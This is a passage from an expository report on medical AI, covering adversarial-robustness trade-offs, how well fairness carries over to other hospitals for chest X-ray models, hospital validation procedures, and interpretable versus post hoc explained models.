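Here p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p at 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The bound can be reproduced with 1,000 examples, assuming the weak features together are always right before an attack. The strong feature is wrong in 50 examples, where it disagrees with the weak ones. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make only 10 mistakes, so it must side with the weak features in at least 40 of those 50 disagreements, or 80%. After the attack, the weak features are always wrong, so the disagreements now occur in the 950 examples where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these from ordinary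 disagreements, so it still sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at most 190 of them right. In the other 50 examples, all the features point to the wrong class, so its accuracy over the full 1,000 is at most 19%.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both conditions. No classifier can do better in both, however much data it is trained on, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the data itself.

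### The reply: real images are further apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image data doesn't look like this. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and cars, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.21 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. After excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images, they found that the separation in all four datasets was at least three times the size of the attack.

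They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are separated. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible example. After an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classifier gets it right. The proof does not apply to the example by Tsipras and colleagues because the noise in its features makes the two classes overlap.

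Yang and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 93.8% on unaltered test images and 0% under attack, while one version of TRADES gave 84.5% and 48.6%. But that TRADES model classified 98.9% of its training images correctly, so it could fit the data but failed to generalize. On a dataset of house numbers, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised one TRADES model's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. Ordinary training with dropout still did better on unaltered images, at 96.7%.

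This is a good answer to the claim that the conflict is unavoidable for clean photographs, but the proof shows only that a good classifier exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that a training method may not find it from a limited set of examples.

The reply also applies less well to medicine. In risk prediction the classes overlap, because two patients can have identical vital signs and test results and yet one gets worse while the other recovers. Medical images can be ambiguous too, and Finlayson and colleagues note that specialist radiologists disagree even on well-defined tasks. Risk models that add up many weak signals from a patient's record may resemble the example by Tsipras and colleagues more than they resemble a set of photographs.

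### Recent results

The clearest medical evidence comes from Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They trained models on five medical image tasks and tested them on the original images, on corrupted versions (with blur, noise, altered contrast and so on), and under attack. The table shows balanced accuracy for two of the tasks:

| | Tissue slides, ordinary training | Tissue slides, adversarial training | Retina scans, ordinary training | Retina scans, adversarial training |
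|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 88.6% | 76.1% | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Corrupted images | 24.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 60.9% |
| Under attack | about 0% | 57.5% | about 0% | 59.0% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the original images by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images in every task except detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary models were using fragile patterns, like the weak features in the example by Tsipras and colleagues. They altered each training image very slightly so that a model would misread it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a specialist, the new training set would have looked like ordinary images with wrong labels. Yet a model trained on it classified 59% of real tissue slides correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The fragile patterns therefore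 carry information about the diagnosis, which a model loses if it ignores them.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often images will be corrupted. For tissue slides, it loses 12.5 points on good images and gains 20.9 on corrupted ones, so it improves overall performance only if more than about 37% of images are as degraded as those in the test. For retina scans, the threshold is about 24%. Few hospitals would accept images that bad so often. Including corrupted images in ordinary training might achieve the same gain with a smaller loss on good images, but Mouton and colleagues did not try this. They also used artificial corruptions and images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

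Other work in medicine mostly agrees that protecting a model against attacks reduces its accuracy. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) says that adversarial training methods usually reduce performance on unaltered images. *SafeMed-R1* (2025), which tested models that answer questions about medical images, reports more encouraging results for the protection itself. Under attack, the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models fell to about 25%, while that of an adversarially trained model fell only from 91.5% to 84.5%.

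The largest comparison, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), used everyday photographs to compare 186 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Bunzel had to compare about half of the models with a related design instead of the same one, but leaving those out still gives average losses of 4 to 14 points. The newest model dates from 2024. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% under attack.

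That last figure may never reach 100%, partly because some attacks in the test evidently change an image so much that the original label no longer fits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also misread many of the altered images that the best model got wrong.

Accuracy under attack also means little without the size of the attack. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), one model correctly classified 92.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 86.4% when each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range, 66.7% at 4/255 and 43.5% at 8/255. Giving unaltered images more weight in training raised this model's accuracy on unaltered images and under the strongest attack. In a larger model, the same change raised accuracy on unaltered images but lowered it under the strongest attack,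 so developers can't assume a fixed trade-off between the two.

Theorists are still proving results both for and against a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that if the type of model is flexible enough, a robust classifier's boundary stays close to the best possible one, and gets closer as the permitted attack shrinks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in its setting, adversarial training generally lowers ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. The two results are compatible because a boundary can be close to the best one and still misclassify more cases.

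A hospital that uses current methods to protect a model against attack should expect to lose several points of accuracy, and should measure the loss on its own task. No one has shown that the loss is unavoidable in medical imaging, but avoiding it would take better training methods than those tested so far.

### Unequal protection

An average can hide which cases pay for the robustness. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The dataset has equally many images of every class, yet the results were very uneven:

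| Class | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |

Cats and dogs, already the hardest classes, lost the most accuracy and got the least protection.

Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes, one more variable than the other. In a medical version, suppose healthy patients' readings on a test average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, sick patients' readings average 13 with a standard deviation of 2, and half the patients are sick. The threshold with the fewest errors is about 9.2, which misses 2.9% of sick patients and raises a false alarm for 1.3% of healthy ones.

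Now suppose an attacker can shift any reading by 1 in the harmful direction. The averages move to 8 and 12, and the best threshold against this attack is about 9.7. Using it lowers overall error under attack from 9.6% to 8.5%, so the model is more robust. But it misses 4.7% of sick patients without an attack and 12.1% under attack, compared with 8.3% under attack at the old threshold. The improvement comes entirely from fewer false alarms among healthy patients. If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, this model is more dangerous than the one it replaced.

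Xu and colleagues' proposed remedy limits how far any class's error may exceed the average, with and without an attack, and gives classes that exceed the limit more weight in training. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reviewed several such methods and judged that the resulting models were still not fair enough. These studies compare classes of images, not groups of people, but a hospital can check both by reporting accuracy under attack for each diagnosis and each patient group.

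Adjusting a model for fairness can also make it less robust. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, applied 12 fairness methods to census, credit and COMPAS data and found a trade-off between fairness and robustness. A hospital should therefore repeat its robustness tests after adjusting a model for fairness.

### Resisting attacks and surviving change

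Adversarial training can make a model perform worse at a new hospital. Suppose an X-ray model can use a real sign of pneumonia and a hospital marker that always agrees with it in the training data. An attacker can change both features, but the square root of the sum of the squared changes can't exceed 1. If the model gives the sign all the weight, the attacker can change its score by 1. If it gives each feature half the weight, the attacker has to split the change between them and can change the score by only 0.71. Adversarial training therefore rewards using the marker, which may be unrelated to pneumonia at another hospital.

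The result depends on how the budget works. If the attacker can change every input by up to 1, both features can change by the full amount, so the score again changes by 1 and the marker gives no protection. Moayeri and colleagues show that under this kind of budget, adversarial training increases reliance on misleading features only if those features have a larger scale than the real ones. In their tests on five sets of photographs, 20 adversarially trained models relied on the background more than ordinary models did, especially when training had limited the combined size of the changes.

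Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which adversarial and distribution robustness improve together. When the size of the change to each input was limited separately, training on adversarially altered data reduced reliance on a misleading feature if that feature was only moderately correlated with the label. It also helped when the correlation was very strong, provided the real feature was easy to learn. The evidence comes from a simplified mathematical model and artificial data, so a hospital can't use it to determine which case applies to its own scans.

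Whether adversarial training helps also depends on the type of shift. Mouton and colleagues used corruptions such as blur and noise, which destroy the fine patterns in an image that attacks exploit. This is probably why adversarial training helped against both corruptions and attacks. A hospital marker is large and clear enough to survive small changes to the pixels, so adversarial training should do little to stop a model from relying on it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning made image models more robust to changes in structure but not in colour. That could be a serious gap for tissue slides, because laboratories stain them differently.

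## Checking whether a fair model stays fair at another site

A shortcut is a feature that goes along with a disease in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease, such as a hospital marker on an X-ray. A patient's age, sex or race can also be a shortcut. Neural networks can estimate all three from a chest X-ray, even self-reported race, which radiologists can't see there. If a model relies on them, a fairness adjustment that works at one hospital may fail at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how often that happens.

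### How a demographic shortcut works

Suppose that at one hospital 40% of patients over 80 have an enlarged heart, compared with 10% of patients under 40, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds of an enlarged heart by four. The shadow raises an older patient's odds from 2:3 to 8:3, a risk of 73%, and a younger patient's odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a risk of 31%. If both patients have enlarged hearts, a model that uses age and a 50% threshold flags the older one but misses the younger one.

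Those risks are correct at this hospital, so using age makes the model more accurate there. At a second hospital, where 25% of both groups have enlarged hearts, the correct risk is 57% for both patients, but the model would still give 73% and 31%.

Some demographic characteristics are real causes of disease, such as sex for breast cancer. Yang and colleagues say that a model should then give the characteristic as much weight as its true effect warrants, instead of ignoring it.

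Models can also learn shortcuts from signs of treatment. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models and found that all did worse at detecting a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on drains mostly finds patients who have already been diagnosed. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar problem with antibiotics.

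### The chest X-ray study

Yang and colleagues used six public sets of chest X-rays, which differ greatly in how common each finding is:

| Dataset | Location | Images | No finding | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – |
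| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% |

The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, each for one of four tasks: recognizing fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, or an X-ray with "No Finding". For each task, they looked at four patient characteristics (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined) and tried six training methods, each with 12 settings and three random starts.

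One method was ordinary training. Two others changed how much each group counted, one by drawing images from small groups more often and the other by giving more weight to the group with the highest loss (GroupDRO). Two were forms of adversarial debiasing in which the second model inferred a patient's group from the network's internal features instead of its predictions. The simpler of these is called DANN. The last method averaged the model's parameters over training.

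The researchers focused on underdiagnosis, so they compared false negative rates between groups for the three diseases and false positive rates for "No Finding", where a false positive means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong. In ordinary models, these rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

To measure how strongly a network encoded a demographic characteristic, they froze the network and trained a simple model to guess the characteristic from its internal features. Networks that allowed better guesses tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age on "No Finding", 0.81 for age on enlarged hearts, 0.71 for race on fluid around the lungs and 0.59 for sex on collapsed lungs. These correlations are consistent with the networks using demographic shortcuts but don't prove it, since a network can encode a patient's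 age without using it to predict disease.

### Fair in Boston

On new patients from the Boston data, ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups. The fairness methods GroupDRO and DANN could close that gap with a similar AUROC. This fits the small losses in accuracy that Rodolfa and colleagues measured in public programmes.

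The fairer models did worse in ways that AUROC does not capture. On "No Finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. The impossibility results made some conflict likely. The fairer models also had lower average precision, a measure that falls when false alarms rank above true cases. A hospital might accept these losses if it only uses the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, but they matter more if doctors act on the predicted risk itself.

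### Less fair elsewhere

The researchers then tested the Boston models on the other five datasets. For every combination of task and characteristic, models that were more accurate in Boston, as measured by AUROC, were generally more accurate elsewhere.

Fairness carried over to other sites much less reliably. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the fairness gap across age groups in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98, so a hospital could have chosen a model on the Boston results alone. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of condition and patient grouping, and positive but below 0.5 in another three. Models on the Pareto frontier in Boston were often no longer on it at the new sites.

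A simple sum shows where a new gap comes from:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

In one example, the researchers trained a "No Finding" model on the Stanford images and tested it in Boston. At Stanford, the model called sick patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. A Boston hospital could not have predicted from the Stanford results that women would be affected more.

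Differences in disease rates between groups explain only part of the unfairness. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced the test images so that every group had the same disease rate, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

### Choosing a model without local data

A developer often has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing among models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary model. For each of 42 combinations of site, task and characteristic, they measured how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was at the new site than that of the fairest model there.

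The best rule for choosing a fair model for a new site was to pick the one whose internal features were least predictive of the patient's group. It worked better than the obvious rule of picking the model with the smallest fairness gap at the original site. Among the training methods, DANN, which is designed to remove group information from the features, produced the smallest fairness gaps at new sites.

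The paper plots the size of this advantage but gives only a p-value in the text, about 10⁻⁹³, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A test on 42 combinations can't produce such a small p-value, so the researchers apparently ran it on 1,000 resampled averages for each rule. If so, the best rule had the smaller average gap in about 77% of comparisons between resamples, where 50% would mean no difference. A closely related rule, which measured the guesses by AUROC instead of accuracy, had the smaller gap in only about 59%.

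Later studies disagree about how useful encoding is as a warning sign. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) adapted one large pretrained network to detect eight findings in the Boston X-rays. The version that used only the network's early layers encoded race most weakly (AUROC 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for the late layers) but had the largest gaps between groups. The researchers measured gaps in AUROC rather than missed cases, so the result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, but it shows that weaker encoding doesn't guarantee fairness.

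Askari and Golnari (2026) ran a more direct test in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. When they erased the information about age, sex and race that a linear model could extract from a network's features, the age gaps in underdiagnosis shrank. This suggests that the encoded information contributes to unequal errors, at least for age. They used only the Stanford images, so the result provides little evidence about new hospitals.

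A hospital can also weaken shortcuts without recording anyone's race or age. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, stretched, shrank and warped the training images. The resulting networks were worse at identifying demographics, and differences in error rate fell by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. The researchers also tried averaging a model's predictions over 12 distorted copies of each test image, which hospitals can do even if they can't retrain the model they bought.

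### Synthetic images for under-represented groups

If a group has few images, a developer can generate more. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images. It could produce images for a given diagnosis and, optionally, a given sex or hospital. The researchers generated equal numbers of images for each group, kept the diseases as common as in the real data, and trained a diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

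One study trained chest X-ray models on Stanford images and tested them on the NIH set. Adding synthetic images to the training data raised the average AUROC at the new site by 5.2% and cut the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. The gap between racial groups fell by 31.7% at Stanford, but the NIH set doesn't record race, so it can't show whether that gain carried over.

The gains varied with the task and the comparison model. On tissue slides from a new hospital, synthetic images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5% over a plain model, but by only 3.2% over a model trained with colour changes alone. On skin images, the method greatly improved detection of high-risk conditions at a new site. However, the diffusion model had already been trained on unlabelled images from that site, and a developer may not have such images.

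Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, generated 565,000 chest X-rays with a model trained on the Boston set. They took each radiology report and produced versions of the X-ray for men and women of four racial and ethnic groups. Training a diagnostic model on these images first, and on 66,000 real Boston images afterwards, worked better than mixing the two. The table compares this model with one that had no synthetic images. Each gap is between the best and worst of eight groups defined by sex and age:

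| Test site | AUROC gap, real only | AUROC gap, synthetic first | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, synthetic first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.110 | 0.104 | 61 points | 52 points |
| Stanford | 0.114 | 0.085 | 43 points | 35 points |
| NIH | 0.210 | 0.168 | 35 points | 27 points |
| Alicante | 0.295 | 0.315 | 60 points | 49 points |

AUROC rose at every site, so these gains did not come from levelling down. The remaining gaps are very large, though, and in Alicante one measure of fairness improved while the other got worse. The researchers didn't test synthetic images without the demographic balance, so the benefit may come partly from having many more images. They also kept an image only if existing software recognized the intended race, sex and age, which could exaggerate differences that a model might use as shortcuts.

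### When more data helps, and which groups to check

Adding training images of a group on which a model performs poorly is a common remedy that doesn't always work. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the number of training images fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. In the Boston X-rays, the model detected fluid in older patients equally accurately whether all or none of the training images came from older patients. But on skin images, leaving out one source of images made the model almost 10% less accurate on images from that source.

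The separation between groups in the pretrained network's internal features was a better guide to whether extra data would help than how rare a group was or how poorly the original model performed on it, neither of which was a reliable predictor. If the network represents images of older and younger patients with the same diagnosis in nearly the same way, what it learns from one group can carry over to the other. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for the case where a developer retrains only the network's last layer. A hospital can measure the separation before paying for more labelled images.

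The patients a model serves worst may not share an age, sex or race. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted skin images into seven clusters by appearance. An ordinary model's AUROC was 0.82 in one cluster and 0.61 in another. They then applied fairness methods to clusters of skin and breast images instead of to demographic groups. With the best method, the average AUROC gap between demographic groups fell from 0.082 to 0.067, and the lowest group's AUROC rose from 0.851 to 0.869. Another method widened the gaps.

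Masroor and colleagues also prove that the loss in the worst cluster is an upper limit on the loss in any demographic group, provided that each group consists of whole clusters. In their data, the clusters mixed ages and sexes, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The evidence for the method is the improvement they measured on test images from the same datasets as the training images.

A good average for a group can also hide patients for whom the model works badly. Suppose a model outlines tumours for radiotherapy, and its outlines overlap with a doctor's by 80% on average in each of two groups. In one group the overlap is close to 80% for every patient, but in the other group it is 95% for half the patients and 65% for the rest. Comparing averages would show no gap. *DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the 25th percentile within each group, the score that a quarter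 of patients fall below. Its training methods raised this score by up to 11.5 points over the best alternatives.

### A procedure for a hospital receiving a model

Developers' reports often contain little of what a hospital needs to judge whether a model will stay fair there. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found that 35% tested their model at an outside centre, where accuracy typically fell by about 6 points. Only 14% compared groups of patients, and none set a limit in advance on the acceptable gap between groups. In Axis Imaging News' *Radiology AI models show diagnostic discrepancies across groups*, Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher on the chest X-ray study, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own data.

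After choosing a fairness measure, the hospital should set the largest gap between groups that it would accept. It can then run the model on recent patients at the threshold it plans to use in practice, without showing staff the results. Doctors should confirm the diagnoses in the same way for every group, because software that extracts labels from radiology reports makes mistakes.

If a model misses about 20% of cases in each of two groups, 123 confirmed cases per group give a 95% interval of about 10 percentage points either side of the measured gap in miss rates. Narrowing that to 5 points takes 492 cases per group. If 3.4% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, as in Boston, finding 123 cases would take about 3,600 X-rays per group. Askari and Golnari counted a disease only if a group had at least 20 positive images. That minimum is reasonable for a research average over many diseases, but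 for a single disease it would give an interval of about 25 points either side.

For each group, the hospital should recompute sensitivity, the false positive rate, AUROC and calibration, with a confidence interval for each gap between groups. Some patients have many X-rays, so the resampling for these intervals should draw patients, with all their images, instead of single images. The hospital should also test separately for likely shortcuts, for example by comparing the model's performance on collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain.

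Suppose the model misses 24 of 150 cases in men and 42 of 150 in women. The gap is 12 points, with an interval from about 3 to 21. If the hospital's limit was 10 points, women are probably worse served, but the test can't settle whether the gap is over the limit. As with a general drop in performance at a new site, the response depends mainly on the AUROC, but here the hospital has to look at each group's:

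| Local result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC is 0.90 for men and 0.89 for women | The threshold or calibration doesn't suit local patients | Retune |
| AUROC is 0.90 for men and 0.78 for women | The model ranks women's risks poorly | Retrain |
| The intervals are too wide to tell | Too few cases | Keep testing, or pool data with similar hospitals |

Retuning is often enough to correct a general shift. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that X-ray models moved to another hospital typically still caught most cases but raised more false alarms, a sign of poor calibration. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the hospital has to check that it doesn't lower any group's sensitivity below the acceptable minimum.

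Retraining requires more data, though perhaps less than hospitals fear. Moroianu and colleagues trained a model on synthetic images, and it then needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match a model trained on 66,000 real ones. Those real images came from Boston, as did the images used to create the synthetic set, so a hospital elsewhere might need more. After either change, the hospital should repeat the test on fresh records.

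The hospital should refuse the model if a serious gap remains after retuning and the hospital has neither the data nor the vendor's permission to retrain it. It should also refuse if missed cases could be fatal and a group has too few cases for a meaningful test, unless radiologists will read every X-ray as carefully as before. A model that passes still needs monitoring after launch, because the hospital's patients and equipment will change.

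## Deciding how interpretable the model must be

A hospital that finds a shortcut or a fairness gap in a model has to find the cause, which is easier if someone can read the model. But a readable model may be less accurate, and an explanation of an unreadable one may be wrong. How much interpretability the hospital should require depends on what people will use it for.

### Four uses and four tests

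| Use | Who needs it | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors before launch | Developers and doctors who review the model | Plant a known fault and count how many reviewers find it |
| Contesting a decision | The patient, applicant or defendant | Put a wrong fact in someone's record and see whether the stated reasons help them find it |
| Improving clinical judgement | The doctor or nurse | Compare decisions with and without explanations, both when the model is right and when it is wrong |
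| Meeting a legal duty | The person affected, a regulator or a court | Change the facts given as reasons and check that the output changes |

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several types of model on records from FICO, a US credit scoring company. The models were about equally accurate but relied on different facts. Scrambling an outside estimate of each applicant's risk raised the prediction loss of a boosted tree model by 18%, but that of an additive model by only 1%. Two lenders could therefore give the same applicant different reasons for a rejection, and both could be describing their models truthfully. The reasons might help the applicant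 correct a mistake in the records, but they wouldn't show what causes people to default.

Auditors also need different kinds of access for different tests. According to *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024), an auditor who can only run a model can measure which inputs affect its output. Checking whether the model's explanations are accurate also requires the real outcomes, and checking whether the explanations are stable requires control over the model's settings.

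### Models that people can read

A small decision tree, like a score card, is easy to follow by hand. It sorts patients using a series of yes-or-no questions and handles combinations of factors well, such as a blood pressure that is dangerous only in older patients. But two patients just either side of a cutoff can get very different risk estimates.

Decision trees quickly become too big to read. A tree that asks up to six questions can have 64 endpoints. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) set six questions as their limit because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) developed trees for deciding whom to treat first. Along any path, earlier endpoints must have a higher risk than later ones, so the tree needs fewer questions to identify the sickest patients. In tests that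 included data on deaths in intensive care, these trees predicted at least as well as other readable models.

An additive model is usually more flexible than a score card. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + …

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

One common way to train it works as follows:

1. The program starts from a baseline that matches the overall rate of the outcome.
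2. It fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using one input, such as age, and adds a fraction of the result to that input's curve.
3. It does the same for every other input, then repeats the cycle until further changes stop helping on patients it hasn't trained on.
4. It looks for pairs of inputs that matter jointly, such as age and cancer, and adds the few that improve the predictions most.

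In one such model of deaths from pneumonia, the baseline is about −2.2, an age of 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else about the patient contributes zero, the score is −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% risk of death. A doctor who doubts that figure can see how much each fact contributed, because the model calculates the score by adding these contributions to the baseline.

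### The asthma rule

That pneumonia model comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which revisited a problem from the mid-1990s. A US project had tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the same kind of data produced the strange rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die.

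The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used the rule to decide on admission could have sent them home without that care.

The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk, and they knew several ways to correct this. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, because they could change the weight it gave to asthma.

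Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model was no less accurate on this dataset. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with two others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate also showed that the records had no values between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

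Ordinary testing would not have exposed the asthma rule. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so the rule made the model's predictions more accurate. Recognizing the danger required a doctor's knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. Deleting the asthma term only partly fixes the model, because related inputs, such as wheezing, can carry some of the same effect, and nobody can tell from the data how many of these patients would have died without intensive care.

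An additive model can also grow too large to review. Caruana and colleagues built another from 3,956 inputs to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so for each patient they showed the six that raised the risk most. Those six terms may help a doctor understand one prediction, but they are a poor way to find other misleading rules like the one about asthma.

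### Explaining a complex model afterwards

SHAP, one of the most widely used post hoc methods, divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% risk, compared with 10% for the average patient. If the model knew only that the patient's blood pressure was low, its expected output would be 20%. If it knew only that the lactate was high, its expected output would be 30%. SHAP reveals the inputs in every possible order and averages the changes:

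| Order | Change from blood pressure | Change from lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | +10 points | +40 points |
| Lactate first | +30 points | +20 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | +20 points | +30 points |

The two values add up to 50 points, the difference between this patient and the average. The general formula, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) give it in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is:

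φⱼ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out input j, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With 20 inputs there are over a million sets, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts designed for a particular type of model.

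SHAP values are easy to misread. In the example, removing the lactate result would lower the expected risk by 40 points, not 30. Under this formula, an input the model never uses can also get a nonzero SHAP value if it is correlated with one the model does use.

LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, giving more importance to the copies most like the original record, and presents the sum's weights as the explanation. The explanation depends on how the program alters the records and which copies it counts as similar.

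LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered records, which often look unlike real people. A dishonest developer can therefore build a model that recognizes these records and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. Popoola and Sheppard cite demonstrations that both methods can miss discrimination hidden this way, and conclude that no post hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

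Honest explanations can mislead too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis, which described COMPAS scores using a simple model with race as an input. COMPAS may have produced the same pattern from age and criminal history, without using race. If so, telling a defendant "you got a high score because you are Black" might summarize the scores correctly but misdescribe how they were calculated. For images, explanations are often heat maps that show which parts of the image a network relies on. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

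This is a strong argument against relying on post hoc explanations when someone needs the model's exact reasoning, as a defendant contesting a score does. It is weaker when a reviewer is looking for faults, because even a rough list of important inputs can help the reviewer find them. For example, seeing antibiotics on such a list for Epic's first sepsis model might have led a reviewer to question their use as an input.

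### How much accuracy a readable model costs

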